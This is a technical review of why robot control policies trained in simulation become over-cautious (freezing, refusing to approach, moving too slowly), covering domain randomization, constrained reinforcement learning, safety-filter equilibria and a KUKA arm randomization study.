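# Over-cautious robots: stalling, refusal and slowness after training in simulation

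## What over-caution is, and how caution is trained in simulation

A robot is over-cautious when its caution reduces task success or speed without a matching reduction in harm. Physical robots show this in three ways. They may stop and not resume, like a delivery robot that halts in a hospital corridor and stays there after everyone has walked past. They may refuse to approach an object, like an arm that reaches toward a glass but stops several centimeters short. Or they may move too slowly to finish, like a walking robot that should cross a room in ten seconds but is only halfway across when the time limit expires. These failures are easy to miss in a safety record because they cause no damage or injury.

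Much of this caution comes from training. Engineers often train robots in simulation, and they build in caution because the real robot will meet people, walls and floors that differ slightly from the simulated ones. This caution prevents some accidents, but it also makes robots do less work than they safely could.

### Policies, simulators and transfer

A policy is the learned rule that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. For a wheeled robot in a lobby, the input might be the direction of the goal and the position and speed of each person nearby. The output might be a forward speed and a turning rate, recomputed many times a second. In reinforcement learning, a common method for learning a policy, a program tries actions, receives a number (the reward) for how well they worked, and adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

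Trial and error is slow on a real machine, and sometimes dangerous, so most of it happens in a simulator, a program that approximates the robot's body, sensors and surroundings. Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), in *TASC*, trained a navigation policy for a commercial service robot in 10,000 simulated rooms at once. About nine hours of computing gave the policy roughly 150 days of driving experience. The pedestrians in those rooms were cylinders with no physical solidity, and an episode ended when the robot came too close to one.

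Sim-to-real transfer means running such a policy on a physical robot, and "zero-shot" transfer means doing so without further training. No simulator is exact. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference between the same policy's scores in the two. A policy that tolerates the mismatch between environments can transfer well despite a sizeable reality gap, and caution is one way to get that tolerance.

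### Three sources of trained caution

Domain randomization varies the simulated physics, sensor noise or appearance during training so that the real robot falls within the range the policy was trained on. A designer who does not know how slippery the real floor will be can train on hundreds of floors, from ice to rubber. Caution arises as a by-product because one policy has to work on every floor. If it cannot identify the floor, short, slow steps are the safe choice everywhere, even on floors with good grip. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, warns that very wide variation can make a policy conservative even on the nominal robot, the one that matches the designer's best estimate. Lee advises measuring the important physics first and randomizing only what remains uncertain. Some variants go further and optimize for the worst simulated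 cases instead of the average. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, judge that this kind of conservatism is worthwhile when the target is unfamiliar and failure would be serious, but otherwise reduces performance needlessly.

In constrained training, the caution is deliberate. The designer defines a safety cost (say, one unit per collision) and sets a budget, and the algorithm maximizes task reward while keeping the expected cost below that budget. The natural comparison is ordinary reinforcement learning, which pursues reward and ignores the constraint. *EigenSafe* (2025), for example, includes a standard algorithm of this kind as a baseline in its simulated tests, which include a running robot that must keep its torso below a set height. A strict enough limit can suppress nearly all activity. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark of simulated, game-like environments, has a hard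 setting in which the first violation ends the episode, and two algorithms that take cost into account became so cautious there that they earned almost no reward. The one exception was a descent into a cave, where one of the two learned to reach the bottom without falling.

A safety filter, or shield, checks each action just before the robot carries it out and leaves the policy unchanged. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) describes such a filter for simulated robot arms. A learned critic estimates the closest the robot will come to failure if it takes the proposed action. The filter allows the action if this leaves more than a small margin of safety. Otherwise, it samples alternatives and picks the acceptable one nearest to the original. The margin allows for the critic's errors, and raising it makes the robot more cautious. Classical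 filters use known equations of motion, but this one learns what is dangerous from simulated runs, so its mistakes can carry over to hardware just as a policy's can. An engineer studying caution can switch the filter off to get a less cautious baseline without retraining.

### How a trial ends

The three basic outcomes of a robot trial are success, an accident and a timeout. Success means that the robot completes the task in time and without an accident. An accident is a collision, a fall or some other harm, and it usually ends the trial immediately. A timeout means that time ran out before either happened. Malmir and colleagues set the limit at 20 seconds in their simulated rooms and treat the timeout rate as the standard proxy for freezing.

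Every trial lands in one of these categories, so fewer accidents can mean more timeouts rather than more successes. A robot that never moves has an accident rate of zero, because it never drives into a wall or drops a glass, but it completes nothing. Training can produce such a robot unintentionally. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes attempts to train walking policies for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, inside a simulator learned from data. With a penalty on the simulator's uncertainty, one policy stood still, with no falls and a speed error of 0.80 m/s. Another fell in every episode. Neither policy was useful in these simulation results, but the motionless one would get a perfect score if only falls were counted.

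The perfect record holds only if nothing runs into the robot. In *TASC*'s simulated crowds of ten, the robot was moving at less than 0.2 m/s in 38% of its collisions with pedestrians, and in most collisions the pedestrian walked into the robot.

Freezing is a narrower idea than timeout. It means standing still, or moving back and forth, when a safe way to continue exists. In dense crowds, roboticists call it the freezing robot problem. It is hard to show that a safe way existed, but *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) does so in a simulated corridor. An obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly sweeps through, moving faster than the robot, which can shelter in a side pocket. Two of the three filters sent the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, so it stayed safe but never reached the goal. The third waited for the obstacle to pass once, then left the pocket and reached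 the goal, which shows that the other two were freezing rather than being prudent. Physical vehicles can also get stuck, in a looser sense. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) reports that in a long hardware experiment with multiple vehicles, deadlock occurred with every filter from one common family, control barrier functions. Pairs of vehicles held similar headings until a separate routine turned them away from each other.

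Timeouts also have causes unrelated to caution. In *Estimate, Don't Imitate* (2026), a physical robot had to push and turn a cube to a target. It reached 19 of 25 goals, ran out of time on four and pushed the cube out of the workspace on two. The same policy succeeded in 99.2% of simulated episodes, which took 26 steps on average, compared with 78 on the physical robot. The real cube responded differently to the same pushes, so the robot kept turning it too far or not far enough, and the slow, repetitive nudging that resulted could look like hesitation.

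Some stops are triggered by the robot's built-in protective limits. The humanoid care robot in *Into My Arms* (2026) halts when commanded torques or joint errors exceed rated limits, regardless of what its policy would have done next. A careful trial log records such stops separately. *Visuomotor Robotic Pruning in Planar Orchards Using Hybrid Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tests a simulation-trained policy on a physical pruning arm, separates trials that hit the 80-second limit, trials that stopped at a kinematic limit (an arm pose from which some motions become impossible) and trials where an operator stepped in to prevent a collision. For most purposes, the trials with operator intervention should be grouped with accidents, since only the operator prevented a collision.

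### Safety margin and transfer failure

When a cautious policy does badly on a real robot, two questions need separate answers: was the caution already present in simulation, and does it reduce harm on the real robot? A safety margin is caution that lowers the rate or severity of harm under conditions the real robot may meet. A transfer failure is a loss of performance that appears, or grows, only when the policy moves from simulation to hardware. A policy can have both a safety margin and a transfer failure, or neither.

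Slowness can be a safety margin. *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026) compares a learned policy with a conventional controller that steers by a map of obstacle costs, both on the physical robot with a handler walking behind it. The policy took 11.7 seconds to get around two obstacles and the conventional controller took 10.5. But the conventional controller led the handler into a rubbish bin on every run, while the policy never put the handler in danger, although the robot touched a planter on two of its three runs. Ranking the two by completion time alone would have favoured the one that was worse for a blind user. This is weak evidence, because each system had only three runs and the conventional controller is a different kind of system, not a less cautious version of the same policy.

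Stopping can also fail to make a robot safer. In simulation, Malmir and colleagues added a rule to their trained policy that halted all forward motion whenever the estimated time to a collision dropped below a threshold. With ten pedestrians and a threshold of 0.5 seconds, collisions fell slightly, from 17.4% to 16.4%, and timeouts barely changed. At 2.0 seconds, timeouts rose from 0.4% to 14.0%, and collisions rose to 30.9% because pedestrians walked into the stopped robot. It is unclear how far this result applies to real people. The simulated pedestrians steered around the robot but never slowed down for it, and the researchers consider a temporary stop the safer failure among real people. They ran the physical robot only with virtual pedestrians.

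### The four-cell comparison

Finding out whether the caution was already there in simulation requires testing both the cautious policy and a less cautious baseline, in simulation and on hardware. The baseline is a policy for the same robot and task, trained without the constraint, filter or extra randomization under study. The success rates below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| | Simulation | Hardware |
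|---|---|---|
| Cautious policy | 90% | 60% |
| Less cautious baseline | 95% | 85% |
| Cautious minus baseline | −5 points | −25 points |

The loss that arises at transfer is the hardware difference minus the simulation difference:

(cautious − baseline on hardware) − (cautious − baseline in simulation) = (60 − 85) − (90 − 95) = −20 points

The cautious policy trails the baseline by 5 points in simulation and 25 on the real robot, so 20 points of the gap arise at transfer. Comparing each policy's drop from simulation to hardware gives the same figure, since the cautious policy loses 30 points and the baseline loses 10. The calculation needs all four results. Someone who tests only the cautious policy may blame caution for the whole 30-point drop, although the baseline also loses 10. Testing both policies only on hardware shows the 25-point gap but not that 5 points of it were already present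 in simulation.

The formula measures the size of a loss but not its cause. Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, ran five robot systems on 45 matched layouts in simulation and on a cheap physical arm, using the same weights in both settings. The study did not concern caution, yet all five systems did worse on the arm, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Galaxea 0.5 went from 67% to 53% and GR00T N1.7 from 56% to 24%. Both are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. With GR00T in the cautious row and Galaxea in the baseline row, the formula gives a loss at transfer of about 18 points, nearly as large as in the invented example. One known cause of the worse results on the arm was that the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, and so easy to knock away. The baseline should therefore differ from the cautious policy only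 in its caution, as far as possible.

All four cells also need the same time limit, which is especially important in a study of slow or stationary robots. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), the simulator ended trials automatically after a fixed time, while operators decided when to end trials on the real robot, for instance when the arm had stopped moving. Applying the simulator's limit to the recorded real trials brought the success rate for one task, turning a mug upright, closer to the simulated rate.

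Hardware trials are also few. If each policy in the invented example ran 20 times on the real robot, the 95% margin of error on the 20-point figure would be about 27 points either way, even if the simulated rates were known exactly. With 100 runs each, it would be about 12 points.

The more cautious policy can also do better on the real robot. *Robust Reinforcement Learning-Based Locomotion for Resource-Constrained Quadrupeds with Exteroceptive Sensing* (2025) found that a model trained with less randomization did best in simulation but poorly when a physical quadruped had to climb steps. The simulation results alone would have made the extra randomization look like over-caution. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), training without randomization made the policy slightly slower even in simulation, and on the real bicycle such policies shook violently and fell at once.

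Finding out whether caution lowers harm requires counting accidents as well as successes. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that the baseline's 15% of failures on hardware consist of 10% accidents and 5% timeouts. If the cautious policy has 2% accidents and 38% timeouts, it has both a safety margin and a transfer failure, with eight fewer accidents and 25 fewer completed tasks per hundred trials. That trade might be worthwhile on a hospital ward but not in a warehouse full of cardboard boxes. If the cautious policy instead has 10% accidents, just as severe as the baseline's, and 30% timeouts, it completes 25 fewer tasks per hundred trials without being any safer, and is over-cautious in either place.

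## Why cautious training can make a robot slow or stationary

A cautious policy can perform worse for four reasons. The same policy may have to work under many versions of the physics. Training may reward waiting more than acting. A safety constraint may treat the simulator's uncertainty as danger, or a safety filter may cancel the policy's motion just in front of an obstacle. Most of these effects already appear in simulation, although sometimes only a test on the real robot shows that the caution was unnecessary.

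### One policy for many floors

Consider a wheeled robot that must be able to stop within a distance d. On a level floor, braking can slow it by at most μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between wheels and floor and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². Its kinetic energy, ½mv², can therefore be no greater than the work that friction does over the braking distance, μmgd. The mass m cancels, and the highest safe speed is

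v = √(2μgd)

A robot that must brake within 1 m can travel at up to 2.8 m/s on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.4, and up to 4.0 m/s on one with a coefficient of 0.8. If its policy must stop it in time on both floors but cannot distinguish them, the robot has to keep to 2.8 m/s everywhere. Every journey on the floor with more grip then takes 41% longer than necessary.

The missing 1.2 m/s could be either a safety margin or waste, depending on the floors the robot will meet. At 4.0 m/s on the slippery floor, the robot needs 2 m to stop and hits the obstacle at 2.8 m/s. If someone mops a hospital corridor once a week and friction drops to 0.4 for an hour, the lower speed is a safety margin, even though it prevents no collisions for the rest of the week. In a warehouse where the friction of dry concrete never falls below 0.8, the same speed is over-cautious. Lee advises measuring the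 floor first, which recovers most of the lost speed. If friction stays between 0.7 and 0.8, the safe speed for the whole range rises to 3.7 m/s.

The robot's speed also depends on whether training optimizes for the average over all floors or for the worst one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward equals the speed in metres per second, a crash subtracts 50, and the robot crashes on slippery floors at 4.0 m/s but not at 2.8 m/s. If one floor in a hundred is slippery, the fast policy has an average reward of 4.0 − 0.01 × 50 = 3.5, which beats the slow policy's 2.8. If one floor in ten is slippery, the fast policy's average falls to −1.0, and average-case training also produces the slow policy. Worst-case training produces the slow policy in both cases, and would do so even if one floor in a million were slippery. One implausible value at the edge of the range can therefore set the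 speed on every floor. Average-case training avoids this when slippery floors are rare, but the robot then crashes on them.

A policy that can infer which floor the robot is on avoids part of the loss, because the robot can drive at 4.0 m/s where there is grip and slow down elsewhere. This takes memory, since no single sensor reading reveals the friction. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a method for safe transfer from simulation, notes that the best policy under domain randomization may need to use its history, but trains policies without memory for simplicity. Lee describes two common ways to add memory: giving the policy its last few observations and actions, or using a recurrent network, which carries an internal state between steps. Both work only if the history contains measurements that help identify the friction.

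That condition is harder to meet than it sounds. The slippery floor can provide up to 3.9 m/s² of deceleration and the other floor up to 7.8 m/s². A robot that never brakes harder than 3 m/s² slows down identically on both, so it cannot tell them apart from its history, however good its memory. To learn which floor it is on, it must brake harder than 3.9 m/s² somewhere with room to slide. A very cautious policy may never brake that hard, and so may never discover that its caution is unnecessary.

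*Light-Loco-Parkour* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much hidden information memory can recover. The team trained one policy for a simulated humanoid with an exact height map of the terrain, then a second to do the same tasks with a depth camera. On a 60 cm box in simulation, the height-map policy climbed successfully 99.9% of the time, the camera policy with recurrent memory 99.2%, and a camera policy without memory 54.0%. On a 75 cm box, the rates were 98.6%, 33.4% and zero respectively, because the moving camera made the box's height hard to judge. The robot failed these climbs rather than hesitating, but a policy that has to brake with the same gap in information would drive as if it were on the worst floor it might meet.

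The slowness is visible in simulation on floors with good grip, but an average over all the simulated floors can hide it. A baseline trained only at a friction of 0.8 crashes on the slippery simulated floors, so the cautious policy scores better overall. On a real floor with a friction of 0.8, the baseline drives at 4.0 m/s and the cautious policy at 2.8 m/s. The four-cell comparison would then show a large loss at transfer, although the cautious policy drives exactly as it did in simulation at that friction. Scoring both policies in simulation at a friction of 0.8 removes the discrepancy.

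### When waiting pays better than acting

The same uncertainty can stop a robot altogether when the action in question is all or nothing. Suppose a walking robot faces a narrow plank. Crossing earns 10, a fall costs 100 and waiting earns 0. If the probability of a fall is p, the expected reward for trying is

10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p

This is positive only when p is below 1/11, or about 9%. If the true risk is 5%, trying earns 4.5 on average, so the robot should cross. But if the average risk under randomization is 12%, trying earns −3.2 on average, so the trained policy waits.

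The simulated planks can average a 12% risk of a fall even if no single plank has that risk. Three quarters of them might have a 5% risk and the rest 33%. A policy that cannot tell the two kinds apart waits at every plank and scores nothing, while one that can crosses the easy planks and averages 3.4 points per plank. If the real planks are all easy, waiting at a hundred of them prevents five falls, worth 500 points under the designer's scoring, but gives up 95 crossings, worth 950.

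The penalties may themselves be wrong, because designers often choose a fall penalty that makes training work rather than one that reflects the cost of repairs. If a penalty of 30 would reflect that cost, crossing is worthwhile up to a 25% risk of falling, and a policy trained with a penalty of 100 is too cautious even when its estimate of the risk is perfect.

*Light-Loco-Parkour* reports that on the hardest simulated terrain, such as stepping stones and balance beams, policies trained from scratch tended to halt in front of the obstacle to avoid falling. The main reward was for matching a commanded velocity, and it dropped quickly, along a bell curve, as the error grew. With that reward alone, the robot never learned to cross.

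The published reward weights suggest why. An upright robot told to walk straight ahead can earn up to 3.1 points per step while standing still: 2.0 for correctly not turning and 1.1 for its posture. Matching the commanded forward speed adds up to 2.0 more, but a slow crossing earns little of that. If the command is 1 m/s and the speed reward's bell curve has a width of 0.5 m/s (an assumed value), creeping forward at 0.3 m/s adds only about 0.3. Ignoring penalties and discounting, and assuming that a fall happens immediately and forfeits the rest of the episode, creeping earns more on average than standing still only if the risk of falling is below about 7%, and a robot just learning to cross stepping stones falls far more often than that.

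The remedy was a bonus of 1.5 points per step whenever the forward speed is between 30% and 150% of the commanded speed. In the same rough calculation, the bonus raises the acceptable risk of creeping from 7% to about 36%. The wide band also lets the robot slow down to place its feet, which a strict velocity reward penalizes. With the bonus, the final policy crossed simulated stepping stones and a balance beam in 99.9% of trials, and the physical robot, a 90 cm humanoid, crossed stepping stones and a plank bridge. The main ablation tests, which remove parts of the system one at a time, all kept the bonus, so they do not show how much it contributed to the success.

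Robots can also halt because they have never experienced what lies beyond an obstacle. While teaching the same humanoid to switch from walking to climbing and vaulting, the team placed a reward behind each obstacle. A policy that had never reached the far side never received that reward, so the team started some episodes there. They also added a reward that grew as the robot approached the target. Hand-written rules for when to begin a vault had failed because small errors in them made the robot start too early or not at all.

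A robot can learn to stand still for reasons unrelated to falling. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) trained a four-legged robot to reach a target 1 to 5 m away within six seconds. It received the task reward only in the last second, but it received penalties throughout for motor torque, abrupt actions and hard footfalls, among other things. The penalties were larger while it walked, and reinforcement learning discounts later penalties relative to immediate ones. In simulation, the policy therefore learned to wait until the last moment and then run.

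The incentive to wait can be strong. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step and 50 steps per second (illustrative values), a penalty postponed by four seconds counts for only 13% of its full value. Waiting doesn't reduce the task reward, as long as the robot still arrives in time. Rudin and colleagues stopped the waiting by adding a penalty of one unit for each step in which the robot moved slower than 0.1 m/s while more than 0.5 m from its target. They later ran policies trained by their method on a physical ANYmal, which climbed a 0.55 m box and jumped a 0.6 m gap.

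A penalty for waiting suits that problem, because the delay achieved nothing. It is less precise when the robot waits because of risk. If waiting at the plank loses 5 points, the robot attempts any crossing with a risk below 13.6%, so it now crosses despite the simulated average of 12%. But it would also cross a real plank with a 13% risk, where trying loses 4.3 points on average under the original rewards. Correcting the risk estimate lets the robot cross the safer planks without also making it cross the dangerous ones.

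A refusal to move is easier to notice in simulation than slow driving, and in both studies the researchers found and fixed it there. It can still first appear on the real robot if the policy estimates risk from sensor data. A policy that crosses good planks and waits at bad ones will stop in front of a good plank if camera noise makes it look bad. To narrow the gap between simulated and real images, *Light-Loco-Parkour* corrupted the simulated depth images with noise, missing patches and a delay of 30 to 60 milliseconds.

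### Constraints that count uncertainty as danger

In constrained training, the designer sets a limit on harm instead of a price for it. If J(π) is the expected task reward of a policy π, C(π) its expected safety cost and B the budget, the problem is to

maximize J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ B

A common method turns the constraint back into a price, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ. The policy learns to maximize J(π) − λ(C(π) − B), and after each round of learning the algorithm adjusts the multiplier:

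λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − B))

Here η is a step size. The penalty weight on harm rises while the policy exceeds its harm budget and falls while the policy is under it, but never drops below zero.

Suppose a fall from the plank has a safety cost of 1 and the budget is 0.05 falls per plank. At the true risk of 5%, the robot could cross every time and stay within budget, but the simulated risk averages 12%. Crossing every time in simulation therefore exceeds the budget by 0.07, and λ keeps rising. An attempt earns 8.8 points on average and incurs a penalty of 0.12λ, so waiting becomes better once λ exceeds about 73. The best policy within the budget crosses at 42% of planks and waits at the rest. Training may not settle smoothly on this policy, because if λ overshoots 73, the robot stops crossing, its safety cost drops to zero, and λ comes down only slowly. If training ends before λ falls back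 below 73, the result can be a robot that never crosses.

Averaging over simulators can also produce a policy that is not cautious enough. In a small example from As and colleagues, every simulator is close to reality but the trained policy is unsafe. With one choice of numbers, a bold action leads to a rewarding but costly state 55% of the time in every simulator, and a timid action does so 50% of the time. In reality the figures are 60% and 55%. If the budget allows 55%, training chooses the bold action, which exceeds the budget in reality, while the timid one would have met it. Some pessimism is needed here, but how much remains to be decided.

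Their answer begins with an upper bound on the real cost:

C_real(π) ≤ average of C_sim(π) + average of [γL/(1 − γ)] × D(s, a)

The first average is over the simulators. The second is also over the states s that the policy visits and the actions a that it takes in those simulators. D(s, a) is the distance between the next states that the simulator and the real robot would produce from the same state and action. L is the most that the expected future cost can change when the state changes by one unit, and γ is the discount factor. The factor γ/(1 − γ) appears because an error at one step can affect the cost of every later step, and it equals 99 at γ = 0.99.

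Nobody can calculate D without data from the real robot, so SPiDR replaces it with disagreement among simulators. At each step, several simulators with different physics predict the next state from the same state and action. The algorithm calculates the variance of each component of their predictions, such as position or speed, and adds the variances together to get a disagreement score, v(s, a). It then trains the policy with a penalized cost,

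c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + κv(s, a)

where c is the ordinary safety cost and κ sets the degree of pessimism. If the penalty is at least as large as the mismatch term in the bound, a policy that meets the budget with the penalized cost also meets it on the real robot. The argument assumes that reality lies fairly close to the range of simulators. If all of them share the same mistake, they can agree with each other and still be wrong.

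The guarantee covers safety but not task performance. As and colleagues acknowledge that any such penalty reduces the set of policies the robot may use, and that the robot may avoid rewarding regions that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation. For example, the simulators might differ on how far the wheels sink into a thick carpet that the real robot would cross without trouble. That difference raises the penalized cost just as real harm would, so the robot takes a longer route, or stays where it is if there is no other route.

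The penalty can also discourage strong actions in general. As and colleagues mapped the disagreement score for a simulated cartpole, a cart that must move back and forth to swing up a hinged pole and balance it. Disagreement generally grew with the size of the push. For any push other than zero, it was greatest when the pole was nearly upright, where small differences quickly grow. Strong pushes therefore drew larger penalties, especially near the upright position, where the pole has to end up.

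The braking robot shows how this leads to slowness. Suppose it is moving at 2.8 m/s, and the friction coefficient is 0.4 in one simulator and 0.8 in another. If it brakes at 1 m/s², both floors provide enough grip, so its next speed is the same in both simulators. If it brakes as hard as it can for a tenth of a second, its speed falls to 2.4 m/s in the first simulator and 2.0 m/s in the second. The penalty therefore applies only to hard braking, even when gentle and hard braking would both avoid the obstacle. A robot that avoids hard braking has to drive more slowly to stop within the same distance.

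An engineer could train with a smaller budget instead of using the disagreement penalty, but As and colleagues point out that this amounts to adding the same penalty in every state, which makes the robot needlessly cautious where the simulators are reliable. The disagreement penalty was still larger than the actual gap in safety cost in all six of their simulated test tasks, though only barely for a walking humanoid. This difference measures surplus pessimism, but not how much task reward was lost because of it.

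The resulting caution is present in simulation from the start, because the algorithm calculates the penalty there. However, one cannot tell from simulation how much of the caution is unnecessary, since that depends on the real mismatch. As and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a range of κ that initially makes the penalty about as large as the safety cost, starting on the real robot with the strongest value in that range, and lowering κ until the measured cost approaches the budget. On a physical model race car and a quadruped, the method stayed within budget with little loss of performance.

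### Filters that cancel the policy's motion

A safety filter can immobilize a robot even if its policy is not cautious. The most widely studied type uses a control barrier function, a function h of the robot's position that is positive where the robot is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. The filter keeps h from falling faster than αh, where α is a positive constant, so the robot must approach the edge more slowly as it gets closer.

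In one dimension, let h be the robot's distance to a stopping line in front of a wall, and let the policy command a speed of 1 m/s toward the line. The filter limits the speed to αh. With α = 2 per second, the filter leaves the commanded speed unchanged until the robot is 0.5 m from the line. From there the distance shrinks exponentially, to 7 cm after one second and 1 cm after about two seconds. Without the filter, the robot would cover the same distance in 0.5 seconds. With it, the robot never quite reaches the line. Stopping is reasonable when a wall blocks the way to the goal, but it counts as freezing when the robot could drive around the obstacle.

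Suppose the goal is at the origin of a plane, and a round obstacle of radius 1.5 centred at (0, 3) lies between it and the robot. The policy commands the velocity (−ax, −y), where a determines how strongly it corrects sideways error. The filter adds the smallest correction that makes the command safe, which for this simple robot points directly away from the obstacle. At the top of the obstacle, (0, 4.5), the command is (0, −4.5), which points straight into it. The filter therefore cancels the whole command, and the robot stands still although the way is clear on both sides.

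The outcome depends on a. If the robot is a small distance δ to one side of the top, the downward command pushes it along the curved edge, away from the top, at a speed of 3δ. The sideways correction pulls it back at aδ. With a = 1, the robot moves away at 2δ, slides around the obstacle and reaches the goal. With a = 6, it returns to the top at 3δ and gets stuck there. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) used this obstacle and these weights (6 sideways and 1 toward the goal) with a closely related controller in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*. In their simulation, even a robot that started well clear of the obstacle, at (4, 4), failed to reach the goal.

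Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, work out where such points occur in general. In the simple case above, a resting point lies on the edge of the safe region wherever the policy's motion points straight into the obstacle. Raising α lets the robot approach faster but does not move the resting point, and neither does choosing a different barrier function for the same region. In a plane with a bounded obstacle, the number of resting points is always odd: 2n − 1, of which n are unstable. The example fits this formula, with one resting point, which is unstable, when a = 1. When a = 6 there are three, the trap at the top and two unstable points near (±1.37, 3.6). Mestres and colleagues also show that a filter can send a robot into an endless loop, so that it never reaches its goal even though it hits nothing.

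All of this appears in simulation if the filter is switched on and the test layouts include a head-on approach. Tests with randomly placed obstacles may miss the problem, because an unstable point holds only a robot that arrives almost exactly in line with it. Real motors can leave a robot stuck at a point it would escape in simulation. With a = 1, a robot 1 mm off the line is commanded to move sideways at only 2 mm/s. In an ideal simulator, the offset grows to half a metre in about three seconds. If the real motors don't respond to commands below 2 cm/s, the robot stays put anywhere within 1 cm of the line.

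Several remedies change the policy instead of the filter's safety condition. Reis and colleagues rotate the controller's preferred direction of approach whenever the robot nears a spot where its motion would point straight into the obstacle. This removed the trap in their simulations. Chen, Mestres and colleagues tune the controller and the filter together in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), penalizing distance from the goal in simulated runs. In numerical experiments with linear systems, this could eliminate the traps while keeping the robot in the safe region. Lawan and Carrasco, also working with linear systems, derive a controller that reaches the goal safely without ever triggering the filter in *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (2026).

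Another approach is to give the filter a second condition that requires progress toward the goal, but this can introduce different unwanted resting points. Mestres and Mousavi (2026) note in *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* that an earlier design of this type did so, and some designs create them in open space, away from any obstacle. A modified version in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) removes the resting points in open space but only some of those at the edge.

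A filter can also check further ahead. In *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies*, Vats, Xia and Figueroa (2026) calculate the smallest clearance along the robot's whole future path. Their filter steps in only if that path would hit something or a disturbance pushes the robot toward such a path, so it does not slow a robot that is about to pass close to an obstacle. They report that it also avoids the head-on resting point, and they validated the method on a seven-joint Franka arm. The method requires a policy whose motion always converges on a single goal within a time that the engineer can calculate, which reinforcement learning policies do not usually guarantee.

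When the robot's velocity varies continuously with its position, none of these methods can do better around an obstacle than leave one unstable resting point. A filter can remove that point only by switching abruptly somewhere between passing on the left and passing on the right. Obstacles with hollows can be worse. Mestres and colleagues give an example in which a trap remains whichever goal-reaching controller the engineer puts behind the filter.

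## Experiments that vary how much the simulation is randomized

Robotics papers often warn that wide domain randomization makes robots over-cautious. The example of the braking robot shows how this could happen. To test whether it does, researchers have to retrain the policy with different randomization ranges and run each version on the same robot. If the warning holds in general, the policy trained on the wider range should be slower or more hesitant on the real robot, and no safer.

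The hardware results do not support it as a general rule. One arm trained with full randomization performed either best or worst in its group, depending on the joint speed used in training. The bicycle robot fell immediately when trained without randomization, but rode a mountain trail when trained with it. One study attributes the poorer results of its widest randomization range to conservative behavior, but those results almost certainly come from simulation.

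### One arm, five ways of training

In *Analysis of Randomization Effects on Sim2Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Josifovski, Malmir and colleagues scored every type of policy both in simulation and on a physical KUKA arm that used only two of its joints. The arm started upright and had to move its tip to a target and hold it there until the trial ended. At each step it lost points equal to the tip's distance from the target, so scores closer to zero are better, and both slowness and inaccuracy worsen the score. If a joint came within 20 degrees of its mechanical limit, the trial stopped and the arm lost points for every remaining step as if it had stayed where it was.

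The team randomized the delay in the policy's observations (up to one second), the stiffness and damping of the joints, and sensor noise (up to 10%). They widened each range until a policy trained without randomization lost more than 10% of its performance, rather than trying to make the ranges realistic.

The team trained one group of policies without randomization and another with all three kinds from the start. The other three groups began with a policy trained without randomization. In "fine-tuning", the team then randomized one factor at a time. In "curriculum" training, it added the factors one after another until all three were active, and in the last group it introduced all three at once. Each type of training ran for 40 million steps from five random starting points. The team then tested the best model for each type of training and each possible order of the factors on the same 50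 targets, both in simulation and on the arm.

Full randomization had the worst score of the five types at the end of training, but the best score of any learned policy on the real arm. The training scale ran from a randomly acting policy to a conventional solver that calculates the joint motions from the arm's geometry. On this scale, full randomization finished 14% short of the solver, and the other four types finished about 4% short.

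| Training | Score in simulation | Score on the real arm | Real trials stopped near a joint limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | −72.0 | −142.5 | 46% |
| Full randomization from the start | −96.0 | −109.1 | 8% |
| Fine-tuning, six orders | −74.6 to −80.4 | −113.0 to −132.7 | 4% |
| Curriculum, six orders | −77.0 to −81.8 | −118.9 to −171.8 | 29% |
| All factors at once after pre-training | −76.5 | −167.5 | 52% |
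| Conventional solver | −66.6 | −77.5 | not given |

The fully randomized policy scored 24 points lower than the unrandomized one in simulation but 33 points higher on the real arm, a relative gain of 57 points. It settled near most targets, while the unrandomized policy jittered visibly around them. Randomization also improved the safety record in this experiment.

The outcome depended on more than the width of the ranges. The policy that had all three factors introduced at once after pre-training used the same ranges for its last nine million steps as the policy that had trained with them from the start, but it still scored 58 points lower on the arm. More than half of its trials ended near a joint limit.

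The ranking changed when Josifovski and colleagues lowered the joint speed in training. In the first experiment, policies trained at up to 57 degrees per second but were tested at 20. The second experiment used a limit of 20 for both training and testing, with the same randomization ranges.

| Training at the lower speed | Score in simulation | Score on the real arm | Real trials stopped near a joint limit |
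|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | −79.1 | −129.1 | 10% |
| Full randomization from the start | −158.7 | −197.2 | 16% |
| Fine-tuning, six orders | −73.7 to −78.3 | −115.2 to −135.2 | 20% |

Full randomization was now far worse on the real arm, where the fully randomized policy trailed the unrandomized one by 68 points. It had already trailed by 80 points in simulation, so the loss arose in training, and transfer slightly reduced it. The result therefore gives the warning little support. The policy does not look cautious either, since it ran into joint limits in eight of 50 trials, against five for the unrandomized policy.

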